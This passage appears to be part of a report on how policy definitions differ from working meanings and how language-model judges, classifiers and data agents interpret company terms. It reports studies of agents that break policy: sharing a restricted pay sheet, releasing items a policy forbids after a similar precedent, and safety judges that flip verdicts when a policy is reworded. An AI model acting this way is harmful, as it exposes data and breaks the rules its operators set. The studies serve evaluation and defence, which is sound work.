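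Carl Horsley's figure that 28% of one organisation's 2,184 documents were out of date has a weaker basis than the two surveys. It comes from one of the short accounts by healthcare staff that Shorrock (2017) gathered for a series of blog posts in *The archetypes of human work*. Eurocontrol's *HindSight* (2017) reprinted Horsley's account in its summer issue. Horsley did not name the organisation or say who judged the documents to be out of date, or by what test. The figure is still plausible, since it lies between the 18% that Sharp and colleagues found and the 44% in the survey of surgical policies.

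Policies lapse partly because nobody has the job of maintaining them. Hemlock's *Progressing Towards Policy Processing Perfection* describes a hospital trust where staff write and review policies on top of their main work. Policies also lapse, according to Horsley, because organisations often write them to satisfy outside agencies and avoid criticism for not having them. Such a policy may go unopened until something goes wrong, when the organisation can say that it had one. A search system that retrieves documents by their wording could rank that policy above a document that staff consult every day.

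A missed review date does not prove that the content is wrong. *Appraisal of World Health Organization (WHO) infection prevention and control guidelines* checked the content of 31 guidelines and judged 13 out of date. The outdated advice included fumigating rooms with formaldehyde, and ten of the 13 guidelines dated from before 2001. A recent review date does not guarantee that the content is current either. A new national guideline on self-harm had come out three months before Sharp and colleagues requested the trusts' policies, so even a policy that matched the 2011 definition might soon have needed revision.

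Several versions of a document may also be in use at once. *Do guidelines influence the implementation of health programs?*, a study of Uganda's health service, found that districts held 2001, 2003 and 2006 versions of the same HIV guideline, with nothing to show whether the later versions replaced the earlier ones. Nearly a quarter of the documents had no publication date. A developer who loaded such a collection into a system could give it several official definitions of one term and no way to choose between them.

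Some documents were not written about the organisation that uses them. *Review of residential and nursing care home policies on safety incident reporting* looked at 25 policies from English care homes. Six homes had the same policy from a specialist company, with only the name of the home changed. The policy's definitions are official, but they contain no information about how any of the six homes decides what counts as an incident.

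Staff may also know little about a document that is sound and current. A study of 16 English hospital trusts, *Procedural and documentation variations in intravenous infusion administration*, found that some policies were not widely known among staff and that others were known but not followed. In *Benchmarking Hospital Practices and Policies on Intrahospital Neurocritical Care Transport*, an international survey about moving critically ill patients within hospitals, 71% of respondents did not know the details of their institution's procedure. However, only 37% of the hospitals reported having one, so some of these respondents may have worked where no procedure existed.

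All these surveys come from health care, where researchers can often get policies because public bodies publish them or must release them on request. Private companies may maintain their documents better or worse than these bodies do.

### Judging the facts and judging the violation

Even if the document is current and clear, a developer might still go wrong by breaking the rule into facts, training a model to recognise each fact, and having a program declare a violation whenever any of them is present. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested whether this method gives the same verdicts as people who apply the rule themselves. They invented four codes of conduct, each with three conditions, and collected 2,000 photographs or comments for each code.

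| Code | An item breaks the code if it has any of these features | Extra violations under factual labelling (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing in an office or school | High skin exposure; text or images on the clothes; short shorts or a short skirt | Less than 8 |
| School meals | High sugar content; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 |
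| Dogs in an apartment building | Large size; poor grooming; aggressive appearance | 15 to 20 |
| Comments in an online forum | Negative remarks about race, religion or similar characteristics; threats; obscene language | Less than 8 |

The researchers recruited 3,373 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. For each item, 20 of them said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the code. The researchers counted a violation whenever someone said at least one feature was present. Another 20 people read the code, decided whether the item broke it, and then marked which features justified their decision. Nobody was in both groups for the same code.

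The factual questions produced more violations than the other method under all four codes. If applying a rule only meant checking its conditions, the two methods would have produced the same share. For an average meal or dog, three or four more of the 20 labellers gave answers that amounted to a violation. For clothing and comments, the difference was fewer than two labellers.

The researchers also tested each item separately for a statistically significant difference between the two groups. The share of items with such a difference ranged from 3.5% for comments to 37.8% for meals. The figure for comments is weak evidence by itself, because up to 5% of items can pass the test by chance when there is no real difference. The evidence that comments differ comes from the average over all 2,000. The figure for meals is far too high to be chance, and it rose to 63% among meals on which the people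 answering the factual questions often disagreed.

One possible explanation is that someone who answers three questions has three chances to say yes by mistake. With a 5% chance of error on each question, about 14% of harmless items would get at least one wrong yes. But this can't explain the whole gap, because for 11 of the 12 features, people who had read the code reported the feature itself less often.

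Missing context did not fully explain the gap. A third group was told the purpose of the factual questions before answering them, for instance to decide whether the clothes could be worn in an office or school. Their answers still differed from those of people who applied the code, and the extra context made no significant difference for meals and dogs. In further checks on part of the data, results did not differ significantly by whether people gave their verdict before or after considering the features, or by whether they were asked about complying with the code or breaking it.

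Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation, because a wrong verdict could harm someone while a wrong description is only inaccurate. The experiment did not test this explanation directly. The labellers were strangers with no shared history and no working meaning of their own, so whatever the cause, a developer cannot avoid the problem by choosing a new rule that no team has had time to adapt.

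The researchers then trained models on each set of labels and tested them on new items. They treated the verdicts of people who had read the code as correct. Models trained on the factual labels were less accurate and raised more false alarms under all four codes. The drop in accuracy was as large as that from adding random errors to 20% to 40% of the training labels, or from discarding 50% to 95% of the data. For comments, replacing the factual labels with direct verdicts raised accuracy by 5.54%, while keeping the factual labels and using a larger model raised it by only 2.12%. Results for comments varied considerably between training runs, so those two figures are less certain than the overall pattern.

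The comparison with random errors is only about the size of the loss. The errors here mostly labeled acceptable items as violations, so more labels of the same kind would not correct them, as with the silent tickets.

The experiment was artificial in several ways. The labellers lived in the United States or Canada, worked for small payments and faced no consequences for their verdicts. A building manager who has to tell a tenant to give up a dog might be even more lenient, or stricter after a few complaints from neighbours. The researchers also chose items in which at least one feature could arguably be present. An ordinary week of school meals or forum comments would probably contain more clear cases, so a smaller share of items would have different labels. The models, ResNet-50 for images and ALBERT for text, were small even in 2023. A more powerful model trained on the same factual labels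 would presumably still learn the excess, but developers today can get a verdict from a language model without training it on labels.

### Recent language models as judges of rules

The closest test on recent language models, *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2025), examines whether they apply only the wording of a rule. Its five experiments compare the judgements of 13 models with people's. In one story, a restaurant bans dogs to prevent noisy disturbances. A blind customer with a well-trained guide dog breaks the wording of the rule but not its purpose, while a customer with an unruly pet monkey does the opposite.

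The rule's wording and purpose both affected the models' ratings of whether someone had broken it, as they did for people. In the experiment with newer models, which included Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 Mini, wording had roughly twice as much influence as purpose. Each model's average ratings correlated with people's at 0.775 or higher, with a median of about 0.91 (1 is a perfect correlation). Wording and purpose both still mattered when the researchers varied the instructions and reversed the rating scale. An earlier experiment used stories that the researchers wrote after the models' training ended, so the models could not have matched people's ratings by remembering published answers.

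Someone who asks one of these models whether a customer broke the rule will therefore get a less literal answer than a checklist would give. This might prevent some of the false alarms that Balagopalan and colleagues found. But Nunes and colleagues did not compare factual questions with questions about violations, so their results do not show whether language models have the same gap. Their stories also explained the purpose of each rule, which many policies leave out. Even knowing the purpose would not be enough to work out a local convention such as closing tickets after 72 hours.

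In a small check in *The Culture Within* (2026), model judges were stricter than people. Three people and two language models decided whether answers to questions about social situations fitted a documented cultural norm. The people accepted 59% of the answers and the models about 49%. One model disagreed with a person in 15 of 105 comparisons and was stricter in 13 of them. The other disagreed in 14 and was stricter in 12. With only three people, the difference may partly reflect how lenient those three were. The people and models answered the same question here, so this gap has a different source from the one in the labelling experiment.

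A model's verdict can also depend on how much of the rulebook it receives. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) found that, across 500 scenarios, models judged a given rule broken less often when they were given the full set of rules than when they were given that rule alone. A developer who tests each rule separately may therefore expect more violations than the finished system will report.

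Rewording a policy can change an AI judge's verdict even when the meaning stays the same. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes a case in which a model judged an AI agent that had republished copyrighted health information. The model called the agent's behaviour safe in all three attempts under the original policy, and safe again under a version rewritten in the passive voice. Under another rewording with the same meaning, it called the behaviour unsafe. This case doesn't show how common such failures are.

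An agent's correct decision on one case can lead it to decide a similar case wrongly. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) tested models small enough to run on a user's device by giving them queues of items to handle under a policy. Some queues contained an item that the policy allowed the agent to release, followed by a similar item that it did not. Every model tested was more likely to release the second item after correctly releasing the first than after handling an ordinary item. The effect was larger when the two items were more alike, for instance when their refund amounts were closer. Writing each item's status next to it removed at least 87% of the effect and generally helped more than repeating the rule.

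None of these errors brings a model closer to how a team uses a term. A model that changes its verdict after a rewording, for example, has only moved away from the official definition. A system built from a document can therefore misjudge cases that the document's author and the team would have decided the same way.

### Scheduling operations in a Canadian hospital

Bhardwaj and Faraj (2025), in *A Quality of Mercy Is Not Trained*, studied a system whose designers had a formal picture of the work that differed from how its intended users worked. A Canadian hospital and a local developer were building a tool to schedule operations. They wanted it to predict how long each operation would take, estimate the risk of overruns and apply several priority rules, so that operating rooms would be empty less often.

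The researchers attended 23 design and coordination meetings (27.5 hours) and shadowed the scheduling clerks for 82 hours over 22 sessions. They also conducted 36 formal and 20 informal interviews (35.4 hours) and read 478 pages of internal design documents. They focused on moments when the designers' assumptions did not fit everyday scheduling, often starting from a problem that a participant had raised. This method is good for finding mismatches, but it cannot show how much of the design fitted the work well.

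The designers learned about scheduling mostly from surgeons and project sponsors, who described it as enforcing existing priorities. One surgeon said that clerks "just fill the slots". Clerks and nurses took no part in developing the system. The researchers saw clerks check informal signs that a patient was not ready for surgery, allow for surgeons who habitually overbooked, and rearrange the day around emergencies and equipment failures.

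One rule in the tool gave priority to patients with the status "Previously Cancelled". The hospital treats major trauma, so emergencies can displace planned operations, and the rule was supposed to compensate patients who had already lost a slot. But it counted only cancellations on the day of surgery, so a patient whose operation was cancelled the night before did not qualify. A clerk mentioned a man who had chartered a plane to get to the hospital, lost his slot and did not receive the status.

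When rescheduling, clerks considered whether a cancellation had hardly affected the patient or had disrupted a long journey or childcare. Extending the rule to the previous week would cover more patients like the man with the plane, but it would also give priority to people who had lost very little, because the date of a cancellation does not show how much it affected the patient.

The tool's other problems came from the records the developers planned to use for training. Surgeons enter a code for each procedure, and the hospital records how long the operation took. Some surgeons chose codes that would get the room equipped as they wanted but had a shorter average duration than the operation they planned. One clerk said a surgeon always put down 2.5 hours for operations that took at least 3.5 or 4.

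Suppose 100 past operations share a code. Eighty were the procedure the code describes and averaged 2.5 hours, and 20 were a longer procedure that averaged 3.75 hours. A model given only the code would predict the overall average of 2.75 hours, which is 15 minutes too long for the ordinary operations and an hour too short for the longer ones. If it were also given the surgeon's name, it could learn which surgeons tend to run over and correct much of the error.

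The recorded durations are harder to correct. Some specialties left preparation time out of a case's duration, and some left out anaesthesia time. If a specialty omits 30 minutes of anaesthesia, a model could predict the specialty's recorded times perfectly and still reserve the room for 30 minutes less than the case needs.

Bhardwaj and Faraj observed the narrow cancellation rule, the clerks' different way of working and the inconsistent records, but no harm from the tool, which was still under development. Patients might lose priority or wait through longer overruns once the hospital uses it, but these are predictions. The study does not attribute the lost priority of the man with the chartered plane to the new tool, so his case is not evidence for or against them. The researchers also do not report how many cancellations the rule missed or how often surgeons used a misleading code.

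The predictions depend on what happens to the clerks. If they can override the tool's schedule, they can still make an exception for someone who has travelled a long way, much as they do now. But the designers aimed to replace discretion with consistency, transparency and efficiency. A hospital that did this would also remove the people who correct for the rule's gaps.

The researchers argue that scheduling may have no single ground truth, because clerks, nurses, surgeons and managers understand it differently. The argument is convincing for priority. Administrators stressed waiting time, while a nurse manager asked whether a patient who had waited almost a year should go before one with cancer. No one can answer that question by improving the records. The argument is less convincing for duration, because the hospital could agree on when an operation starts and ends, and time it accordingly.

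In HindSight's collection, the anaesthetist Emma Plunkett describes older scheduling software that predicts the length of an operation from the average of similar past cases, without considering the particular patient, surgeon or anaesthetic. Plunkett calls it crude but the best available, and says that staff feel they have failed when a case takes longer than predicted. The hospital could test whether the Canadian tool does better by comparing the tool's predictions with the time each room is in use, and by having clerks review the patients who lost a slot but received no priority.

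## How language models read a company's terms

The designers of the Canadian hospital's scheduling tool had to decide which cancellations counted before the tool could give priority to cancelled patients. A language model can answer a question about cancelled patients without that decision, because it has already learned the public meaning of "cancelled". This third meaning competes with the official definition and the working meaning, and a model can apply it without anyone noticing. Andrew Halterman and Katherine Keith, who study how researchers use language models to measure political concepts, call this risk "silent failure" in *What is a protest anyway?* (2025). The model produces plausible labels but doesn't flag ambiguities that an expert would ask about.

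### "How many active users last month?"

Suppose a manager at a software company asks a chat system about the company's active customers. The system can search the company's documents and query its database. Under the company's policy, customers are active if they opened the product while signed in during the calendar month. The product team leaves out customers who opened it and did nothing, since many of them clicked on a notification by accident. In ordinary English, anyone who opened the product could be called active.

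| People who opened the product last month | Number | Active under the policy? | Active for the product team? | Active in ordinary English? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who signed in and did something | 450,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Customers who signed in and did nothing | 130,000 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Employees using test accounts | 20,000 | No | No | Yes |
| Visitors who never signed in | 400,000 | No | No | Yes |
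| Total | 1,000,000 | 580,000 | 450,000 | 1,000,000 |

The system reaches its answer in four steps, and each meaning can enter at any of them.

1. The system searches for relevant material. The policy would supply the official definition, and the product team's past queries would supply its working meaning. If the search finds neither, the model has only the public meaning.
2. The model chooses a table. Several tables may have "active users" in their names, and one of them may include visitors who never signed in. A data dictionary could identify the table that fits the policy, and past queries could show which one the team uses. A model that goes by the name alone is relying on the public meaning.
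3. The model writes a query in SQL, the standard language for databases, and adds filters that determine which rows to count. The policy excludes test accounts because they don't belong to customers, but the table may not mark them, and analysts may remove them using a list they keep elsewhere. The model also has to decide whether "last month" is the calendar month or the past 30 days.
4. The system runs the query and reports a number. If it answers only "You had 580,000 active users", a product manager may assume that all of them did something, and an outsider may assume that the figure includes everyone.

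A system can also mix the meanings. If it finds the policy and chooses a table of signed-in accounts, but has no information about the test accounts, it would answer 600,000, which fits none of the three meanings. That figure is only about 3% above the correct one under the policy, so a manager who compared the two might blame a delay in the data.

### Missing and contradicted knowledge in SAP's data

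A model that interprets tables by their names may do well on public data but badly on a company's own data. Bodensohn, Brackmann and colleagues (2025) measured this difference in *Unveiling Challenges for LLMs in Enterprise Data Engineering*, using real customer data from SAP, a German business software company. In one task, *column type annotation*, a model looks at a table and chooses from a list what each column contains, such as "Product Cost Collector" or "Amount Difference in Local Currency".

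The researchers used 100 tables from the customer's system and compared the results with those for a public collection of sports tables. They gave the models the column names and three rows of each table. The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1.

| Columns to identify | GPT-4o Mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
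| Public sports tables | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| SAP customer's tables, about 200 possible types | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| SAP customer's tables, all 5,089 types | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Columns that the customer had added | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 |

Customers typically don't publicly document the columns they add, if they document them at all, so a model can't have learned about them. But most of the fall in scores happens before these columns are included, and it has other causes too. The SAP tables were wider than the sports tables, 43% of their cells were empty, and many of their column names were abbreviations. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.27 to 0.52 when the researchers asked about one column at a time while still showing the whole table, though this cost about 12 times as much. The change gave the model no new knowledge of the company, so part of its difficulty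 must have been handling large tables.

When the prompt included column names, removing every value from the cells hardly changed the scores, so the models were relying mostly on names. This is risky because SAP's customers sometimes use a standard field for a different purpose, as Bodensohn and colleagues point out. Alter also describes this workaround. A model that relied on such a field's name, or on any public documentation of it, would get the meaning wrong.

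The researchers also tested whether documentation helps. SAP has its own query language for analysing business processes, SIGNAL, which resembles SQL but differs in some of its rules. The models had to translate 200 requests in ordinary English into SIGNAL. With only a short instruction, no model got more than 7% right. With three example queries, the models got between 18% and 29% right. Adding SIGNAL's documentation to the examples helped only Llama 3.1, which rose from 29% to 35%. The other three models did worse than with the examples alone, and GPT-4o fell from 27% to 20%.

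With the documentation in its prompt, GPT-4o still wrote 75 queries with syntax errors. In 50 of them it grouped or sorted results by column name, as SQL allows, although SIGNAL requires a column number. The prompt contained explicit rules against such mistakes, and the researchers were surprised by how strongly the models kept to what they had learned. The long prompt also caused errors because the models confused column names from the documentation's examples with those in the request, so a bias towards SQL does not fully explain the low accuracy.

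A model has learned nothing about a column that a customer has added, so a good description of it would conflict with little that the model already knows. SIGNAL's grouping rule is harder to convey because it contradicts a rule of SQL that appears throughout public text. Company terms such as "resolved" and "active user" are closer to the grouping rule, since the model has already learned a meaning for them. A developer can check whether a model lacks a definition or has learned a conflicting one by adding the definition to the prompt and asking again. If the answers still follow the ordinary sense, more documentation of the same kind will probably not help much.

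### Whether models follow definitions or the names of labels

The models in the SAP study date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. In a related test of models from 2026, researchers in political science examined whether a model that sorts texts into categories follows the codebook's definitions or the ordinary meanings of the category names.

Whether a model follows the definitions in a project's codebook matters because projects define the same word differently. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, includes rallies in support of a person or policy. CAMEO, another widely used scheme, excludes such gatherings from its protest category. Halterman and Keith (2024) gave this example in *Codebook LLMs* and designed several tests of whether a model follows the codebook it receives. In one, they added a rule that a category did not apply to any document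 that discussed an elephant, then added a sentence about elephants to some documents. In others, they replaced the category names with neutral ones such as "LABEL_1", or swapped the names so that each was paired with another category's definition.

The two small models tested, with seven and eight billion parameters, did poorly on the elephant test and did worse with neutral or swapped names than with the original ones. In one case, a model classified a party's promise of more money for education as support for welfare, although the codebook excluded education from that category.

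Better codebooks can improve a model's accuracy without necessarily making it follow the definitions they contain. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) asked four small models to classify what one political actor did to another, using 15 categories. The categories depend on fine distinctions. For example, a prisoner who announces a hunger strike is making a threat, one who carries it out is protesting, and one who ends it after negotiations is yielding. The average F1 score rose from 0.457 when the models had only the category names to 0.633 when they also had definitions, examples and rules for difficult cases. But when the researchers swapped the names, no method scored above 0.2 for following the new pairings of names and definitions. Reversing the order of the entries in the fuller codebook changed 21% of the answers.

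Some original names remained in the instructions and definitions when the names were swapped, which gave the models conflicting guidance. He and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of this flaw on the low score from the pull of familiar names. The tests with neutral names had the same flaw, but the models scored 0.57 using short definitions and 0.52 using the fuller codebook. They could therefore use definitions reasonably well when the name had no ordinary meaning that conflicted with the definition. A company might get better results by calling its metric "AU-2" instead of "active users" in the prompt, although these studies did not test that.

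In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when a developer also supplies examples or fine-tunes the model. They first gave a small model, Mistral-7B, codebooks that put every definition under another category's name. For reports of American protests, the model followed the new definition in 11% of cases and kept the original label in 56%. For sentences from party manifestos, the figures were 3% and 30%, and most of the other answers fitted neither. A model ten times as large, tested on fewer documents, also kept the original label more often than it followed the new definition.

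The researchers fine-tuned two small models on examples that people had labelled under the original codebooks. Accuracy under those codebooks improved on all three datasets. But when the researchers swapped the definitions, both models kept the original labels more often than before training, by 5 to 29 percentage points. Fine-tuning reliably improved how well the models followed the new definitions in only one of the six combinations of model and dataset, by two points. A company that fine-tunes a model on old tickets and later changes its policy may therefore find that putting the new policy in the prompt has little effect.

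Examples in the prompt had a strong influence too. When the definitions had new names but the examples kept their old labels, Mistral's F1 score for following the new definitions was about 0.02. After the researchers relabelled the same examples to match the definitions, the score rose to between 0.49 and 0.70, depending on the dataset. If a support desk gave a model its policy on "resolved" along with past tickets that agents had closed after 72 hours of silence, the model would probably follow the tickets.

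A company is unlikely to give the word "rally" the definition of a march, and a model that treats such a prompt as a mistake may be making a sensible guess. Mishra and colleagues present the swap as a stress test and note that it does not show whether models can learn new boundaries for a category. Most company definitions differ from the ordinary sense of the word only in some cases.

A later experiment comes closer to that situation. In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) gave three newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5, competing published definitions of the same concept. The models labelled each text as included, excluded or impossible to decide. The researchers also paraphrased some definitions to see how many labels wording alone would change.

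For protest, switching to a competing definition changed 40% to 47% of the labels on average, depending on the model, while a paraphrase changed 6% to 12%. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, labeled 9% of the 3,249 texts as protests under the narrowest definition and 72% under the widest. Switching definitions had a larger effect than paraphrasing for all six concepts and all three models.

The researchers did not compare the labels with correct answers, so these differences do not prove that the models applied each definition correctly. The best evidence that the models did so comes from a revision of the Crowd Counting Consortium's codebook, which stopped covering strikes and strikers' pickets in 2024. One text described nurses picketing a hospital at the start of a strike. All three models included it under the 2021 edition and excluded it under the 2024 edition, giving the exclusion of pickets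 as the reason. Across all the texts, Claude Sonnet 5 moved 309 from included to excluded and 14 the other way. The other two models showed the same pattern.

The size of the effect depends on the texts. The researchers deliberately included borderline protests, and ordinary news would probably contain fewer. For hate speech, they drew comments at random and the models labeled hardly any as hate speech, so a new definition changed only 3% to 5% of the labels. A large change can also have a cause other than the definition. Claude Sonnet 5 received texts in batches of up to 50 and often gave every fake news claim in a batch the same label. When the researchers reran one of these batches with the same prompt, all 50 labels changed.

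The newer models can evidently use a clear exclusion that narrows a familiar word. It is less certain that they would follow a definition that gives the word a very different meaning. The studies in which models kept to the meanings they had learned used older or smaller models and stranger definitions, and either could explain why the results differ. The earlier study *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (2025) also reports that models sometimes followed a conflicting definition and sometimes relied on what they had learned.

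Companies can run a similar test on their own terms by having a model label the same cases with the official definition, with a paraphrase of it and with no definition. If removing the definition changes no more labels than paraphrasing it does, the model may be using the term's public meaning. The same result could also occur because the official and public meanings agree on those cases, so the sample should include some where they differ, such as silent tickets.

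### Data agents at OpenAI and LinkedIn

A system that answers questions from a company's database first has to find the right definition. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, January 2026) describes one such system. OpenAI has about 70,000 datasets, and its data platform has more than 3,500 internal users. One employee complained of spending a lot of time working out how similar tables differed, since some included logged-out users and others did not. Someone asking about active users could get a very different number depending on which table the agent chose.

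The agent, which ran on GPT-5.2, draws on six layers of context:

| Layer | What it contains | What it can reveal about a term |
|---|---|---|
| Table usage | Column names, links between tables and past queries | How analysts count in practice |
| Human annotations | Experts' descriptions of tables and columns | The intended meaning and known exceptions |
| Code enrichment | Information from the code that produces each table | Which events and users the table includes |
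| Institutional knowledge | Messages and documents, including metric definitions | The official definition, and sometimes how teams depart from it |
| Memory | Corrections that users or the agent have saved | Filters that are hard to infer from the other layers |
| Runtime context | Live queries to the database | What the table contains now |

Xu and colleagues conclude that "meaning lives in code". Column names and past queries show how a table is structured and used, but the code that builds the table contains assumptions that appear in neither. The agent can read this code to find out, for example, whether a table covers only traffic from OpenAI's own ChatGPT product.

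The claim is convincing for data that software records automatically. If a program adds a row whenever someone opens an app, the code shows exactly what creates a row and which rows a later step removes. The claim is less convincing for values that people choose. The code behind the support desk's "resolved" button would show that a staff member had clicked it, but not that staff click it after 72 hours of silence. Even for automatic data, the code doesn't show which of two correctly built tables an employee means. OpenAI evidently found the code insufficient, since its agent also uses experts' descriptions and saved corrections.

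The agent's defaults can also introduce a meaning the user did not intend. The agent asks for clarification when a question is unclear, but if the user does not reply, it may assume that a question about business growth concerns the last seven or 30 days. It lists its assumptions next to the answer, so a reader who checks them can see which period it used.

The post describes regular tests in which OpenAI compares the agent's queries and results with handwritten queries and their results, but it does not report how often they match or give any other accuracy figures. In one example, the agent had been working on a question about daily users for more than 22 minutes without its memory layer, but took 82 seconds with it. This single example does not establish how much memory usually speeds up the agent, or whether the faster answers are correct.

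*Text-to-SQL for Enterprise Data Analytics* (Chen, Bundele and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system at LinkedIn, a chatbot that writes database queries for employees. The company has millions of tables, and "click-through rate" means one thing to employees who work on notifications and another to those who work on search. The researchers collected 133 questions from experts in ten product areas, together with correct queries. They tested the chatbot with different amounts of information and used a language model to grade the results.

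| Information available to the chatbot | Queries correct or close to correct |
|---|---|
| Table structures only | 9% |
| Also groups of tables that the same people use | 11% |
| Also descriptions and other details of tables and columns | 24% |
| Also example queries | 49% |
| Also written domain knowledge and explanations of jargon | 42% |
| Also the popularity of tables and how people usually combine them | 48% |

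Example queries made the biggest difference. They contain the tables and filters that employees use, so they can show a working meaning that isn't in any document. Written domain knowledge seemed to make the results worse, and Chen and colleagues suggest that some of it may have been irrelevant. But they ran each version only once, and the drop from 49% to 42% is about nine questions, so it could be chance.

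A query that runs without errors may still answer the wrong question. Adding steps to select context and repair queries raised the share of executable queries from 66% to 96%, but the share of queries that were correct or close to correct rose only from 46% to 48%.

Human experts then reviewed the production version's answers to 124 of the questions and rated 53% as correct or close to correct. The most common fault was a wrong filter, which affected 24% of the answers, while 4% combined tables wrongly. Queries often apply definitions through filters, as with test accounts and active users, but the 24% presumably also includes mistakes unrelated to definitions. The 53% is a generous estimate of how often the answers gave the right number, because under the scoring rules a query with the wrong date filter could be "close to correct" even if it miscounted active users.

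LinkedIn's results come from models released in 2024, mainly GPT-4o, so they don't show how well OpenAI's newer agent works. Both companies rely on past queries and human descriptions as well as formal definitions, which is some evidence that neither found the definitions sufficient.

Neither approach fully settles which of two teams' meanings to use. Ishita Daga, who builds data agents at Tesla, gives an example in the talk *Enterprise Agents Have a Structure Problem* (2026). Two teams want the average time for a milestone. One measures from the end of the previous milestone to the end of the current one, and the other from the start of the current milestone to the start of the next. If the previous milestone ended on day 0, the current one ran from day 10 to day 20, and the next began on day 22, the first team would report 20 days and the second 12.

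Both calculations are correct, so a bigger model would not help unless it could identify which one the user wanted. Storing both in a list of approved metrics still leaves the user to choose. Daga wants agents to select the metric based on who is asking, and considers this an open problem. LinkedIn's chatbot partly does this by setting a default product area from the employee's position in the organisation. That default could mislead someone who works in search but wants the notifications team's figure, unless they remember to change it.

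### When the agent cannot see the deciding fact

An agent can have the right definition and still lack the facts it needs to apply it. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) gives the example of a manager who asks an assistant to share the onboarding folder with a new engineer. The folder contains a handbook, a software setup guide and a "Team Reference Sheet". The sheet contains pay guidance that only managers and human resources (HR) staff may see, but HR has temporarily put the sheet in this folder. Nothing the agent can see reveals the restriction, so it shares all three files.

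Wu and Gong, who work at the software company Atlassian, describe *policy-invisible violations*. In these cases, the user is entitled to make the request and the agent's action looks appropriate, but whether it breaks a policy depends on a fact missing from the agent's context. That fact might be who is allowed to see a document, whether a contact still works for a client, or where information earlier in the conversation came from.

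Researchers wrote 60 cases in which the obvious action would break a policy and 60 similar cases in which it would not. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, worked through them with simulated office tools, and people reviewed all 600 results. The models broke the policy in 90% to 98% of the first group of cases. These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the cases to hide the deciding fact and told the models to be proactive and avoid unnecessary questions.

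The researchers then added the general rules to the prompt but still hid the facts about particular files and people. Across the five models, violations fell from 95.3% to 40.7% of the risky cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still broke the policy in 25% of cases, and the small GPT-5.4 nano in 85%. Since the deciding facts were hidden, the models may have become more cautious rather than better at recognising restricted files. The reported errors on the safe cases include only policy violations, so they do not measure how often a model refused or delayed a legitimate request.

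Unclear rules and missing facts therefore need different remedies. To know that the Team Reference Sheet is restricted, the agent needs a recorded value, such as a label for the sheet's permitted audience. A clearer definition of "restricted" would not be enough. Wu and Gong built a checker, Sentinel, that has access to these records. Before an action goes ahead, Sentinel applies it to a simulated copy of the organisation's data and checks whether the result would break any of seven conditions. Its verdicts on the models' original actions were 93.0% accurate, compared with 68.8% for a simple check of visible content alone.

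Sentinel's records covered every person and document in the test, and few companies could provide records that complete. In a real HR department, staff might all know that the sheet is confidential and never label it, so Sentinel would have no record of the restriction. Or someone might have marked the sheet "internal", which HR staff understand as "HR only" but everyone else reads as "any employee". The checker would then find a label but could still let the new engineer have the file.

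## Recovering working meanings from traces and from people

A developer who wants to know what HR staff mean by "internal" could look at who has opened the files with that label. If only HR staff have, "HR only" is a plausible reading, although other employees may never have needed the files. The developer could also ask HR. Access records are a kind of *trace*, a record left by work itself, such as an event log, a past query, program code or a message. With traces, a developer can check thousands of cases with little effort, but they rarely show why people acted as they did. People can give their reasons, but they may leave things out or describe their own habits wrongly.

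### Comparing an event log with the prescribed process

*Process mining* is a family of methods for studying work through event logs. *A Novel Token-Based Replay Technique to Speed Up Conformance Checking* (Berti and van der Aalst, 2020) defines an event log as a set of cases, each with an ordered list of events. At a support desk, a case would be one ticket, and its events might include "fix sent" and "marked resolved", with the time of each. *Conformance checking* compares the log with a model of the expected process to find cases that depart from it. If the model comes from a policy, this compares records of work-as-done with work-as-prescribed.

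One long-established way to make the comparison is *token replay*. The analyst draws the process as a series of steps with a position before and after each one. A token marks how far a case has got. Each step consumes a token from the position before it and produces one in the position after it. A program then replays the events of a case in order. If an event needs a token that is not there, the program inserts one and counts it as missing. Any token left behind at the end counts as remaining. The *fitness* of a case is

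½ × (1 − *m*/*c*) + ½ × (1 − *r*/*p*)

where *m* is the number of missing tokens, *c* consumed, *r* remaining and *p* produced. A case that follows the model exactly has a fitness of 1.

As a constructed example, suppose the support desk's policy prescribes four steps: the desk receives the ticket, an agent sends a fix, the customer confirms it, and the agent marks the ticket resolved. The replay of a ticket that an agent closed after 72 hours of silence goes like this:

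| Stage of the replay | Produced | Consumed | Missing | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program places a token at the start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ticket received | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fix sent | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Marked resolved, with no confirmation in the log | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The program removes the token at the end and finds another still waiting for the confirmation | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

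The fitness of this ticket is ½ × (1 − 1/4) + ½ × (1 − 1/4) = 0.75. A ticket with a confirmation has one more step, so its replay produces and consumes five tokens, and its fitness is 1.

To calculate fitness for a whole log, the analyst adds up each count over all cases before applying the formula. Suppose the log has eight tickets, five with a confirmation and three without, the same proportions as among the desk's 800 "resolved" tickets. The replay then has three missing and three remaining tokens, and it produces and consumes 5 × 5 + 3 × 4 = 37 tokens. The fitness of the log is 1 − 3/37, or about 0.92.

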